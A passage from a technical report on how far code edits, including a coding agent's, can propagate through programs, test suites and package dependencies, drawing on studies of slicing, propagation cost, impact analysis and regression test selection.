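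The averages below are percentages of each program. The last column shows how much of the program's code ran at least once.

| Program | Static, backward | Union, backward | Union, forward | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayTracer | 45% | 20% | 5% | 87% |
| JSubtitles | 86% | 11% | 8% | 72% |
| NanoXML | 25% | 19% | 10% | 63% |
| java2html | 82% | 6% | 3% | 61% |
| dynjava | not computed | 4% | not computed | 25% |

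The paper's abstract gives sizes of 25–45% for static slices and 5–10% for forward union slices. The static range fits only two of the four programs, since the other two averaged more than 80%. Comparing the two ranges is also unfair because all the static slices were backward.

Union slices miss any influence that the chosen inputs didn't trigger, while a static slice should include it. The true average for a program should therefore lie between its union and static figures. That range is narrow for NanoXML, at 19% to 25%, but for java2html it is 6% to 82%, which is too wide to be of much use. The bounds are also rough, because Szegedi and colleagues counted source lines for the union slices and intermediate-code statements for the static ones.

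Szegedi and colleagues argue that union slices can stand in for static ones, because the slices soon stop growing. Half of the inputs they designed to reach different parts of a program produced slices more than 95% of the final size. But the share of code that had run levelled off at the same time, and code that never runs can't appear in a union slice. In java2html, 39% of the code never ran. The researchers suspect that their tests for JSubtitles and java2html were less thorough. A plateau suggests that more inputs of the same kind would add little to the slices, but an agent's edit may well matter for inputs of another kind.

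The forward figures bear most directly on edits. There were many more small slices among the forward ones than among the backward ones, but the largest were about the same size in both directions. (The averages differ here because the tool started slices only from assignments and conditions but counted other kinds of line in the results.) Most lines influenced little in these runs, and a few influenced a great deal. A developer who has seen twenty small edits do no harm therefore still knows little about the next one, which may change a function like `round_money`.

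### From statements to files

Developers grant permissions by file, so it helps to have a measure that works by file too. The best known is propagation cost, the share of a program's files that a change to a randomly chosen file could affect. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, give the calculation. Draw a square matrix with a row and a column for each file, and mark row *i*, column *j* if file *i* uses something in file *j*. Then add a mark for every indirect dependence, however long the chain, and mark each file as depending on itself. This completed matrix is called the transitive closure. With *N* files, and *v*<sub>*ij*</sub> equal to 1 for a marked cell and 0 for an empty one,

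propagation cost = (sum of all *v*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / *N*².

Suppose the shop has a fourth file, `report.py`, which calls a function in `invoice.py` to list the month's invoices:

| | `money.py` | `invoice.py` | `refund.py` | `report.py` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **`money.py`** | itself | | | |
| **`invoice.py`** | direct | itself | | |
| **`refund.py`** | direct | | itself | |
| **`report.py`** | indirect | direct | | itself |

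Eight of the 16 cells have a mark, so the propagation cost is 50%. Each column shows which files a change to one file could affect. A change to `money.py` could affect all four files, and a change to `invoice.py` could affect two. A change to either of the other files could affect only that file.

Suppose the agent can write only to `money.py`, and it adds a call there to a function in `report.py` that logs unusually large amounts. `money.py` now depends on `report.py`, which already depended on `money.py` through `invoice.py`. These three files now form a cycle, so a change to any of them could affect all four files. Thirteen of the 16 cells now have marks, and the propagation cost rises to 81%.

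The file matrix is cruder than a slice. If `refund.py` uses one function from `money.py`, the matrix marks it as affected by an edit to any function in that file. The matrix can also miss real effects. Baldwin and colleagues count function calls, class method calls and definitions, and subclasses. The `getcontext` edit let `invoice.py` change refunds through a shared setting, without either file calling the other, so the cell for that pair would stay empty. A low propagation cost therefore doesn't prove that an edit's effects will stay local.

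### How far the percentage can be trusted

In *Decoupling Level*, Mo, Cai and colleagues measured propagation cost in 108 randomly chosen open-source projects and 21 industrial projects from their partners. The average was 21% and the median 18%. Values ranged from 2% to 72%, so knowing that an agent may edit one file is very little help in predicting how much of a project it could affect.

Mo and colleagues, who were mainly interested in the measure's faults, found that it tends to fall as the number of files grows: 70% of the open-source projects with more than 1,000 files scored below 20%, against about 48% of the smaller ones. The shop example shows why this can be misleading. If we add four files that neither use nor are used by any other file, the matrix has 12 marks in 64 cells and the propagation cost drops from 50% to 19%, although a change to `money.py` can affect exactly the same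 files as before. The number of files an edit could affect is often more informative for a reviewer, since 10% of 5,000 files is 500, while 40% of 100 files is only 40.

Propagation cost also tracked structural change poorly. In one commercial product, its standard deviation over 20 releases was about half the average, even though the product's architect confirmed that nobody had restructured it. In another, an unfinished clean-up left large cycles of files, but propagation cost rose only from 8% to 9%. Mo and colleagues were promoting a rival measure, which did better in both cases.

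Across 41 projects in Java, C, C++ and C#, propagation cost correlated at 0.53 to 0.68 with measures of how much developers' changes overlapped, such as how often separate commits revised the same files. These measures come from maintenance records, though, and don't show whether changing one file altered the behaviour of another. The shop's program is in Python, so the figures apply to it only loosely.

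### The core

Real software also contains cycles like the one among the shop's three files, but on a larger scale. Baldwin and colleagues analysed 1,286 releases of 17 applications, mostly written in C and related languages. They call the largest group of files that all depend on one another the core. In 67% of the releases, the core contained more than 6% of the files and was at least 1.5 times the size of the next largest such group. The median core held 9% of a release's files, and the largest held 75%. The team studied widely used programs whose code it could obtain, so the 67% doesn't describe software in general.

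An early version of the Mozilla browser, from April 1998, had about 1,690 files, of which 561 were in the core. Another 448 files depended on the core without belonging to it. An agent with permission to edit only one core file could therefore affect 1,009 files, or 60% of the program. The core also depended on 225 files outside it, and a change to any one of those could affect at least as many files.

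Together, the core files and the files they used made up 46% of the program. If a developer had made only three randomly chosen Mozilla files writable, there would have been a more than 80% chance that at least one of them could affect 60% of the program. The files that a real task requires aren't random, but nothing suggests that shared files are less likely to be among them.

By late 1998 Mozilla's core had grown to 680 files. The developers then reorganised the code to make it easier for outsiders to work on, and in the December release the core had 223 files. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* compared Mozilla with the Linux operating system and found that Linux was more modular before the reorganisation, meaning that its parts depended less on one another. After it, Mozilla became the more modular system.

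The redesign mainly reduced the share of files that were dangerous to edit. In December the core held 15% of the files and another 46% depended on it, so a change to a core file could still affect about 61% of the program. But the share of files with that reach, which were those in the core or used by it, had fallen from 46% to 18%. Three files chosen at random now had about a 45% chance of including at least one of them.

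Programs that do the same job can differ just as much. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) paired open-source products with commercial ones of the same function and found differences of up to a factor of eight in how far a change could spread. The open-source product was more modular in every pair. In the 2014 data, an open-source program for managing finances had 3.4% of its 466 files in its core, while its commercial counterpart had 69.6% of 471. Telling an agent to edit only one file would restrict its effects far less in the commercial program.

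A developer can't see how much an edit can affect by looking at the files or their imports. *The Architecture of Complex Systems* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2010) compares two systems of similar size and density of direct dependences. By the paper's slightly different definition of a core, one system had none and the other had a core of 37% of its files. The difference came entirely from indirect dependences.

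You can't identify the core from the folder structure either. In version 2.3.39 of Linux, 118 of 2,419 files belonged to the core, and they were spread over eight of the ten top-level folders. Ten of the 18 files in `mm`, which manages memory, were core files, as a cautious developer might expect, but so were 18 of the 1,051 files in `drivers`, which contains the code for individual devices. An agent allowed to edit only `drivers` could still have changed those 18 files, and a change to any of them could have affected every core file in `mm`.

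## How accurately can tools predict what an edit will affect?

The size of a program's core shows how far edits can reach in general, but a developer reviewing one edit wants to know what that edit will affect. Change-impact analysis tries to predict this. It can use slices, but many tools instead follow calls between whole functions, which is less precise but much faster.

### Following calls backwards

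A call graph has an arrow from each function to every function it calls. To predict what an edit to `round_money` may affect, a tool follows the arrows backwards from `round_money` to the functions that call it, then to the functions that call those, until it finds no new ones. Tests are functions too, so the search also finds the tests that can reach the edited code.

Suppose the shop has four tests, all written when `round_money` used half-even rounding. One covers `export.py`, which builds the name `"round_money"` from two strings at runtime and looks up the function by that name. The agent now switches `round_money` to half-up rounding.

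| Test | Amount it rounds | Does the search find it? | Result after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `test_round_money` | 2.125 | Yes | Fails |
| `test_invoice` | 2.125 | Yes | Fails |
| `test_refund` | 2.124 | Yes | Passes |
| `test_export` | 2.125 | No | Fails |

Shawn Bohner, who worked on impact analysis from the 1990s, gave names to the sets needed to score such a prediction. The candidate set *C* holds the parts that the tool predicts, here the first three tests. The actual set *A* holds the parts that the edit really affects, here the three tests that fail. The false positives are the members of *C* that are not in *A* (`test_refund`), and the false negatives are the members of *A* that are not in *C* (`test_export`). Two fractions summarise the result:

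precision = |*C* ∩ *A*| / |*C*|  and  recall = |*C* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|.

Precision and recall are both 2/3 here. Neither is enough alone, because a tool that lists every test always has a recall of 1. Researchers therefore often also report the F-score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

The score counts `test_refund` as a wrong prediction, but the edit did change refunds. The test still passes because it uses an amount that both modes round to 2.12. When the actual set consists of failing tests, some apparent false alarms are real effects that no test detects.

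### Seventeen thousand small faults

In *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016) tried this search on ten open-source Java projects totaling about 454,000 lines. They made about 17,000 mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change, such as `<` replaced by `<=`. They ran each project's tests on every mutant and took the failing tests as the actual set. They excluded mutants that made no test fail from the scores, so the study doesn't measure effects that the tests missed.

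The team compared four call graphs. The first came from an existing tool, JavaPDG, and the second is the team's own basic graph of ordinary calls. The third adds the class hierarchy, so a call to `fee` on a `Payment` also leads to the `Refund` version. The fourth adds fields, the variables stored in objects, so an effect can pass from a method that writes a field to one that reads it.

The results for Gson, Google's library for converting Java objects to and from JSON, show the benefits and drawbacks of the additions. They are averages over 703 mutants in which the team had changed a comparison. A prediction is complete if it includes every failing test.

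| Call graph | Complete predictions | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaPDG | 34% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Basic | 36% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| With class hierarchy | 93% | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| With hierarchy and fields | 94% | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

With the basic graph, the search missed at least one failing test for 64% of the mutants. Adding the class hierarchy cut that to 7%, but then only about one in six of the predicted tests failed. Whichever graph the team used, the prediction matched the failing tests exactly for 2% of these mutants.

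Musco and colleagues prefer the basic graph because it had the best F-score more often than any other graph. That makes sense for a developer who wants a quick hint about which tests to run first. But in a scope check, missing an effect is usually worse than running an unnecessary test, so the graph with the class hierarchy is the better choice for Gson despite its lower score.

Even the fullest graph misses some effects, and how often it does so depends more on the project than on the kind of change. Its predictions were complete 94% to 96% of the time in Apache Commons Lang, a collection of general-purpose Java functions, but only 39% to 55% of the time in Apache Commons Collections, which provides data structures.

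Musco and colleagues looked into some of the worst predictions and found that one cause of missed tests was reflection, a Java feature that lets a program choose a class or method by name while it runs. `export.py` does the same thing in Python. A tool that reads only the program's text may be unable to determine which name will be chosen, so the arrow is missing from the graph. The tool could treat such a call as one that might reach anything, but it would then predict far too much. Musco and colleagues suggest warning the user when a project uses reflection. They also traced some misses to a cause outside the graph, where tests of a file-handling library ran in parallel and failed because they interfered with one another's files on disk.

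Each of the team's own graphs took at most 11 seconds to build, and searching one to make a prediction took less than 45 milliseconds on average. Running a project's tests took between 3 seconds and six and a half minutes. JavaPDG, which works out dependences between statements before it produces a call graph, took more than 40 hours on the largest project.

Precision can improve if the tool learns which calls tend to pass effects on. In *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction*, Musco, Carette and colleagues (2016) weighted each arrow in the call graph from 0 to 1 by how often earlier mutants broke tests along paths through it, and ignored arrows below 0.2. On 6,000 mutants of two Java projects, precision rose from 0.52 to 0.74 while recall stayed at 0.85. But the team trained and tested on the same kinds of artificial change, and an agent's edit could easily send an effect through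 a call that had carried none before.

### Which tests can a developer skip?

Developers already rely on impact analysis when they use regression test selection, which runs only the tests that a change might affect. A selection method is safe if it never omits an existing test that could reveal a fault in the changed program, a definition that Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold made standard in the 1990s. This definition assumes that nothing else, such as the clock or the contents of a database, changes between the test runs before and after the edit.

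Winter (1998), in *Managing Object-Oriented Integration and Regression Testing (without becoming drowned)*, calls an analysis precise if it selects only what the change affects. In one example, a dialog window for choosing fonts has five classes that all depend on one another. After an edit to a single method, a class-level analysis would require retesting all five classes. Tracing the calls between methods showed that only one other method needed retesting, which Winter says reduces the work by about 90%.

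Ekstazi, a test selection tool for Java, does well even though it tracks dependence by whole files rather than in finer detail. It records which files each group of tests uses while running, then checks after an edit whether any of those files have changed. *What helped, and what did not?* (2021), a comparison of ways to make automated testing cheaper, states the rule that a test can be skipped if none of the files it depends on has changed.

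The rule works because, as shown earlier, a file can't affect a run that never touches it. Recording real runs also avoids the problem with reflection. When `test_export` runs, the process loads `money.py`, and the recorder logs this no matter how `export.py` got the function's name. After the rounding edit, a tool like Ekstazi would therefore select all four tests, including the one the call graph missed.

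It would also select all four if the agent had only corrected a comment in `money.py`, assuming it compares the text of source files. The extra runs take time, but recording files adds little overhead and the savings are still large. Vasic, Parvez and colleagues adapted Ekstazi to Microsoft's .NET platform and found that it cut testing time by an average of 44% on 11 open-source projects. On a much larger project inside Microsoft, it cut testing time by 65%, on top of what the company's build system already saved by skipping unchanged modules.

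Tools can also work out the dependences from the code without running the tests. *An Extensive Study of Static Regression Test Selection in Modern Software Evolution*, by Legunsen, Hariri and colleagues, investigated this approach and found good precision when tracking dependence by class, according to a summary in *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026). Java programmers usually put each main class in its own file, so tracking by class is close to tracking by file.

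Files are a good unit for tracking dependencies, even though file permissions fail to limit an edit's effects. Ekstazi records every file that a test uses and skips the test only if none of those files has changed. By contrast, protecting only `refund.py` leaves `money.py` unprotected, although refunds depend on it too. Before a developer makes `money.py` writable, a harness could use records like Ekstazi's to list every test that has ever loaded the file. The list would include tests for refunds and exports as well as invoices.

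Such a list would cover only behaviour that some test exercises, and the records can be incomplete if tests share a process. Suppose the agent adds the `getcontext` line to `invoice.py`, and `test_invoice` runs just before `test_refund` in the same thread. `test_invoice` then leaves half-up rounding on for `test_refund`. If the recorder links `invoice.py` only to the test that loaded it, the tool could wrongly skip `test_refund`.

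### When almost everything is affected

Safe selection skips few tests if most tests depend on most of the code. Chianti, an early impact analysis tool for Java, compares two versions of a program and lists the tests that the changes may affect. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) summarises an evaluation in which Chianti listed an average of 52% of the tests of a program called Daikon.

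At Google's scale, even a small share of the tests is too many to run after every change. According to a paper in the proceedings of the 2021 Upper Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium, the company groups tests into larger units called targets and collects changes until it has, say, 100. It then runs each necessary target once for the whole batch. The disadvantage is that when a test fails, any of the 100 changes could be responsible.

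Facebook instead uses a model to predict which tests are worth running. Machalica and colleagues trained it on features of each code change and on the tests' past results. This gives up safety, since the model may skip a test that would have failed. According to *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026), large organisations accept that risk because, in systems with several languages and many communicating parts, build graphs are too inaccurate and recording which code each test runs becomes infeasible.

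A model can also use file locations to predict what an edit will affect. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) estimates how closely a file and a test are related partly from their positions in the project's folders. This takes little compute and works in any programming language, but folders are a weak guide to the most dangerous files. In Linux, for example, the core is scattered across folders.

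### Couplings in the commit history

Some files depend on each other in ways that no call graph shows. Suppose `invoice.py` writes a file with columns in a fixed order, and a script in another language reads that file. Neither program calls the other, but anyone who changes `invoice.py` to add a column has to change the script too.

The project's history often reveals such pairs. Benkoczi, Gaur and colleagues (2018), in *A Design Structure Matrix Approach for Measuring Co-Change-Modularity of Software Products*, define two files as co-changing if developers committed them together at least once. They credit Gall, Hajek and Jazayeri with the first study of dependencies in commit histories. Zimmermann and colleagues later mined these histories for rules that predict further changes. If developers had changed `invoice.py` in 20 commits and the accounts script in 16 of those, a rule with 80%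 confidence could warn an agent that changes only `invoice.py`.

Static dependence and co-change overlap, but researchers don't fully understand how they are related. Geipel and Schweitzer, cited by Benkoczi and colleagues, studied Java projects and concluded that static dependences alone don't reliably indicate how easily software can evolve.

Co-change history can also miss real links between files and suggest false ones. A new file has no history, and two files may share a commit only because someone fixed two unrelated things at once. The history also reflects how people were working at the time. Benkoczi and colleagues measured how far co-changes could spread through Octave, a program for numerical computing, in each year from 1993 to 2017. The figure for its main source files fell from 675 in 1997 to 158 in 1998 (only the relative size matters). They suggest that the figure fell because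 Octave had moved to the GNU project, and note that its main developer then concentrated on maintenance for some years. An agent's edit in 1998 could still have had effects that the co-changes from that year didn't suggest.

Co-change is best used as a source of extra warnings when checking an agent's edit. It shows which files people have needed to change together, but the dangerous case in the shop is a file that nobody thought to change. If developers had always edited `money.py` alone, its history would show no connection with refunds.

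### Can language models make the prediction?

A language model can use names, comments and bug reports, so it might find connections that a call graph lacks. To test this, Stengg and colleagues took 263 commits from 22 Java projects and labelled each changed piece of code by hand as either a direct fix for the reported bug or a change that the fix made necessary. A tool had to predict the second group from the first. Their tool, katIA, starts with the direct callers and callees of the changed code, and a language model then removes some candidates and adds others.

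| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links in the code only | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Direct links, then one prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
| Direct links, then three agents using the same model | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |

The three-agent version had roughly twice the F-score of using the code links alone, but it still missed about two-thirds of the code that developers had to change. In an earlier study by the same group, GPT-5 with simple prompts had a median F-score of zero, meaning it found nothing correct for at least half of the commits. The best models available in late 2026 are much more capable than any of these and may do better.

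The scores look much worse than those for mutants, but the task is different. The tool had to name code that developers went on to change or create, including methods that didn't exist yet. Even people found this hard to judge. When three researchers independently labelled 100 commits, their lists of consequential changes overlapped by only 51% on average. The task also leaves out code that behaves differently but wasn't edited, so `refund.py` would count as unaffected even though the rounding edit changes its behaviour.

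### Giving agents a map

Better predictions would help agents, because agents often break things they weren't asked to touch. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of successive requests and examined where each chain first went wrong. Regressions were the most common first failure for every model, at 37% to 55%. Language models classified the failures, so the percentages are approximate. In 94% of the places where a regression occurred, a test meant to protect existing behaviour failed, so running the right test would have revealed most of the regressions.

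*CodePlan* (Bairi, Sonwane and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to supply an agent with dependence information. It built a dependence graph of the repository and updated it after every edit by GPT-4. Fixed rules then determined what to look at next. If the model changed a method's inputs or output type, for example, CodePlan added the method's callers to the list of code to edit. For some changes, the rules used both the old graph and the new one, which caught links that the edit added or removed.

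CodePlan completed the task and passed the final checks, such as building without errors, in five of six repositories. Versions that relied on error messages from the build system or type checker to find the next edit passed in none. Bairi and colleagues point out that error messages miss some changes in behaviour, since a method that starts returning False instead of True still builds. CodePlan also needs wide permissions, because its tasks involved changes to between 2 and 97 files. An agent allowed to edit only the first file could not have made the others consistent with it.

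Current agents mostly navigate a repository by text search, and they may keep doing so even when given a better tool. In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered an agent an optional call-graph tool on 20 tasks, but it mostly kept to plain text search. They therefore wrote the call relationships into the code as comments, such as a list of the functions that call the one below. With these comments, Codex found all the functions it needed to edit slightly more often (by 2.2 percentage points), and its behaviour varied about half as much from run to run. The study didn't measure whether its edits also broke less.

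Alonso and colleagues tested a tool, TDAD, that analyses a Python repository and writes a text file listing the relevant test files for each source file. It finds them through calls, imports and naming conventions, such as pairing `test_money.py` with `money.py`. The agent is told to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair whatever fails. The team ran a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, on 100 real bug reports with the default prompt, with added instructions to write tests first, and with TDAD's text file plus short instructions for using it.

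| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Working tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.1%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.9%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.8%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30%) | 25 (33%) | 25 (33%) |

Alonso and colleagues emphasise that the share of broken tests fell by 70%, from 6.1% to 1.8%, but nearly all of this improvement comes from two tasks in Astropy, an astronomy library. In one, the agent broke all 322 tests with the default prompt and 12 with the map. In the other, it broke all 80 with the default prompt and produced no patch with the map. If these two tasks are excluded, the share of broken tests is 1.8% without the map and 1.7% with it. The share of patches that broke something did not fall, even with the two tasks included.

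The bad result for test-first instructions depends just as much on a few tasks, since four of them account for 683 of the 799 broken tests. The map may well prevent occasional large breakages, but two tasks are too few to establish that. A second experiment, with a different model and 25 tasks, can't settle the question because the agent broke no tests with or without the map.

The evidence for giving agents the results of selected tests is somewhat better. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system that makes programs faster, uses records of which code each test runs to choose tests after every round of edits, and returns any failures to the agent. This cut the number of tests it ran by 47% to 99%, depending on the repository, and more of the final patches were correct than when the agent decided how to test its own work.

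How much the agent learns from a selected test depends on what the test checks. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) gave agents a selection of a project's existing tests to help them find and fix bugs. When this didn't help, it was mainly because the tests covered the general area but missed the specific faulty behaviour. The shop's `test_refund` has the same weakness. A perfect map would lead the agent to it, but the test would still pass because it refunds 2.124.

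## How do effects spread through software packages?

Much of the code in a running program usually comes from outside its repository. A package is a versioned bundle of code published for reuse, and registries such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) and Maven Central (for Java) store packages for download. An agent can bring in code it didn't write by editing a program's list of packages, and if it edits a package itself, it can change every program that uses that package.

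### What one new line can install

A project lists the packages it uses directly in a manifest, such as `requirements.txt` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript. Each entry has a name and usually a range of acceptable versions. In npm, for example, `^16.13.1` accepts version 16.13.1 and any later version below 17.0.0. A package manager picks a version for each entry, then does the same for the packages that each one requires, and so on until nothing is missing. Programmers call this dependency resolution.

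Suppose the shop's manifest has a single line, `webserver>=3.0`, and the developer makes only the manifest and `invoice.py` writable. To send invoices as PDFs, the agent adds the line `pdfinvoice>=2.0`. The registry holds these invented packages:

| Package | Newest version | Requires |
|---|---|---|
| `webserver` | 3.4 | `textkit>=1.0` |
| `textkit` | 2.3 | nothing |
| `pdfinvoice` | 2.1 | `fontbox`, `imagekit`, `textkit<2` |
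| `fontbox` | 1.6 | `compress` |
| `imagekit` | 5.2 | `compress`, `colours` |
| `compress` | 1.3 | nothing |
| `colours` | 0.9 | nothing |

Before the edit, the shop ran on two packages, `webserver` 3.4 and `textkit` 2.3. The one-line edit added five more (counting `compress` once, although two packages need it). It also replaced `textkit` 2.3 with an older version, because `pdfinvoice` only accepts `textkit` versions below 2 and pip, Python's standard package manager, installs one version of each package. If `webserver` uses `textkit` to format the refund confirmation page, that page may now look different.

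npm would keep `textkit` 2.3 for `webserver` and give `pdfinvoice` its own older copy. That avoids the change to the refund page but installs a sixth extra package. It can also cause a new problem, described in *why npm dependency trees are so big* (2026): if a package stores settings in its own variables, each copy has separate settings. Ruby's package manager, Bundler, picks one version for the whole application and refuses to install anything if no version suits every package.

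A reviewer who reads the manifest diff sees one new line and none of the code in the five packages. The file-level guarantee still holds when the agent stops. The new code arrives later, when a developer or the shop's server next installs the packages. Some packages also run scripts during installation.

Many projects also have a lockfile, which *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) describes as a record of the exact versions that the package manager chose. The lockfile's diff would list the five new names and the older `textkit`, but still not their code. Protecting the lockfile is a good use of a path rule, because a strict install command such as `npm ci` stops with an error if the manifest and lockfile disagree. That command can't install the new packages until someone updates the lockfile. But an agent that can write only to the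 lockfile can still change which version of `textkit` the shop runs.

### The same manifest on another day

Without a lockfile, a program can change while its repository stays the same. Anugerah and Martin-Jones, in *The Surprise of Multiple Dependency Graphs*, examined webpack, a popular JavaScript tool whose manifest names 23 packages. They counted about 6.2 × 10<sup>42</sup> combinations of versions that satisfy all the direct and indirect requirements. The combination a developer gets depends on factors such as the operating system, the project's other packages and the date.

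npm, pip and Rust's Cargo choose the newest acceptable version of each package, so what they install can depend on the date. On an average day, the set of packages installed changes for 6.22% of the packages in npm's registry and 4.63% of those in PyPI. Go instead picks the oldest version that meets every requirement, and *dependency resolution methods* (2026) explains that the same manifest therefore always gives the same versions, even without a lockfile.

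A scope check that runs *P* and *P′* side by side should use the same locked package versions for both, apart from those that the edit itself changed. If a tester installs the packages for *P* on Monday and those for *P′* on Tuesday, a difference between the two programs may come from a new release rather than the agent's edit.

### How many packages a typical package relies on

The shop's five extra packages are few by npm's standards. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) built a dependency graph from the public records of 676,539 npm packages, covering the registry's history up to April 2018. The average package listed 2.8 others in its manifest but relied on about 80, directly or indirectly. About 40 people could publish new versions of those packages. Any of the 80 could read files or use the network with the application's full rights, because JavaScript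 doesn't separate the privileges of different packages. Anugerah and Martin-Jones give more recent averages of more than 85 direct and indirect dependencies for an npm project and more than 20 for a Maven project.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured each package's reach, the number of other packages that rely on it directly or indirectly. Each of the top five reached between 134,774 and 166,086 packages, or 20% to 25% of the registry. In one attack, someone persuaded the maintainer of event-stream to hand over publishing rights, then put malicious code in the package. Event-stream had a reach of only 5,466, and at least 1,165 other packages reached as many.

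The averages are less reliable than the individual counts. By the paper's definitions, the average reach must equal the average number of packages relied on, for the same reason that backward and forward slices have the same average size. The researchers point this out, but they report an average reach of about 230 and an average of about 80 packages relied on. The two figures can't both follow the stated definitions, so they are best treated as rough magnitudes.

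### Having a package and calling it

All these counts treat a package as a single unit, so a project that calls one function out of a thousand counts as exposed to the whole package. In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) measured how much difference this makes, using publicly reported security flaws in Java packages. They identified all the dependencies of about 3 million package versions released on Maven Central in one year. They then built a call graph covering each package and its dependencies, and searched it for a path from the package's own methods to a method that developers had changed to fix a flaw. The analysis took about two months on a large server.

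By the package count, about 40% of the versions were exposed to a known flaw. Only about 14,000, or roughly 0.5%, had a call path to the flawed code. The two methods also disagree about which flaws matter most:

| Package with the flaw | Versions that include it | Versions with a call path to the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| `jackson-databind` | 233,430 | 1,153 |
| `netty-codec-http` | 142,177 | 90 |
| `dom4j` | 47,820 | 1,438 |

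A harness that flagged everything downstream of a changed package would raise many false alarms. The file matrix used to calculate propagation cost has the same weakness.

The gap would probably be smaller for an ordinary package update. A security fix often changes only a few methods, while a new release may change hundreds, and a program is more likely to call at least one of those. The method count can also miss flaws if the team couldn't identify the commit that fixed them. A search that stopped three levels deep in the dependencies still found 94% of the affected versions, while one limited to direct dependencies found 56%.

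### Do tests notice a change in a package?

Many developers let a service such as Dependabot propose package updates and accept them if the project's tests pass. *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2021) measured how much package code such tests cover in 521 Java projects. On average, the tests ran 55% of the package functions that a project called directly, and 26% of those it either called directly or could reach through other packages.

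A test can run a changed function and still pass, as `test_refund` did. In 262 of the projects, Hejderup and Gousios planted 1,122,420 small faults in package functions that the tests ran. The tests caught an average of 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. Multiplying those rates by the coverage gives a very rough estimate that, across all the package code a project can reach, tests would catch about a quarter of faults in direct dependencies and a tenth in indirect ones.

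Uppdatera, the researchers' impact analysis tool, compares the old and new source of a package and follows calls from the changed functions back to the project. It flagged 74% of the faults in direct dependencies and 64% in indirect ones. The researchers also examined 22 real updates by hand and judged four to be unsafe, but the projects' tests passed on three of them. Uppdatera flagged all four unsafe updates. It also raised false alarms on 7 of the 15 safe ones, often by flagging rewritten functions that still did the same thing.

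Uppdatera missed many of the planted faults because of reflection and code generated at runtime. `jackson-databind` was one of the libraries involved. Mir and colleagues used a similar kind of call graph, so their count of 1,153 for that package is probably too low.

### When an agent edits a library

Suppose the shop publishes `money.py` as a package called `shopmoney`, and other companies use it. The latest version is 1.4.2. An agent switches `round_money` to half-up rounding, and the shop releases the result as 1.4.3. Every company whose manifest lists `shopmoney>=1.4,<2` can get the new rounding the next time it installs its packages without a lockfile, even though nobody there has edited a file.

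The version number is supposed to warn a package's users. Under semantic versioning, which uses the form major.minor.patch, a new major number means that existing code may stop working, a new minor number means compatible additions, and a new patch number means compatible fixes. But most registries don't check whether the number fits the change, and the shop's staff may sincerely regard half-up rounding as a fix.

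Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, reviewed 97 studies of breaking changes, meaning changes to a library that make existing code fail. A syntactic breaking change alters the interface, for example by removing a function or adding a required input. In a language such as Java, the compiler usually catches it. A behavioural breaking change alters what the code does but not its interface. The new `round_money` is an example, because it keeps the same name and input and still returns a `Decimal`.

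*Who Broke Me?* (2026) reviews a study of 1,519 changes to npm packages that maintainers had marked as breaking, of which 1,034 (68%) were behavioural. The sample therefore leaves out every change that nobody recognised as breaking, which would include `shopmoney` 1.4.3.

A behavioural change can break someone's program even when it is an improvement. When scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, changed the default value of one setting in a classifier, the accuracy of a program that relied on the default rose from 0.05 to 0.82. However, anyone who had published the old results could no longer reproduce them. *Who Broke Me?* cites a finding that changed defaults in scikit-learn affected 35% of the programs studied.

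Even syntactic breaks occur in releases whose version numbers signal compatibility. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026) uses 157 Java package updates that stopped a project from compiling. Of these, 63 were minor releases and three were patches, so 42% should have been compatible under semantic versioning. Because all 157 were chosen for causing breaks, they can't show how often updates do so. For npm, *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports a study of 384 packages in which 11.7% of dependency updates led to breaking changes.

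More careful numbering wouldn't solve the whole problem, because users also rely on behavior that no interface specifies. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that if an interface has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) gives examples from compilers, where code comes to rely on the order in which a hash table happens to list its entries or a sorting function arranges equal items. The `shopmoney` interface may never have specified half-even rounding, but a customer's accounting program could still rely on it when checking totals.

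The law makes it hard to choose *S*, the set of behaviours that a task may change. The shop can list the callers of `round_money` in its own repository and ask whether each should change, but it has no such list for a public package. If it declares that only documented behaviour counts, an edit may be within scope and still break a customer's program.

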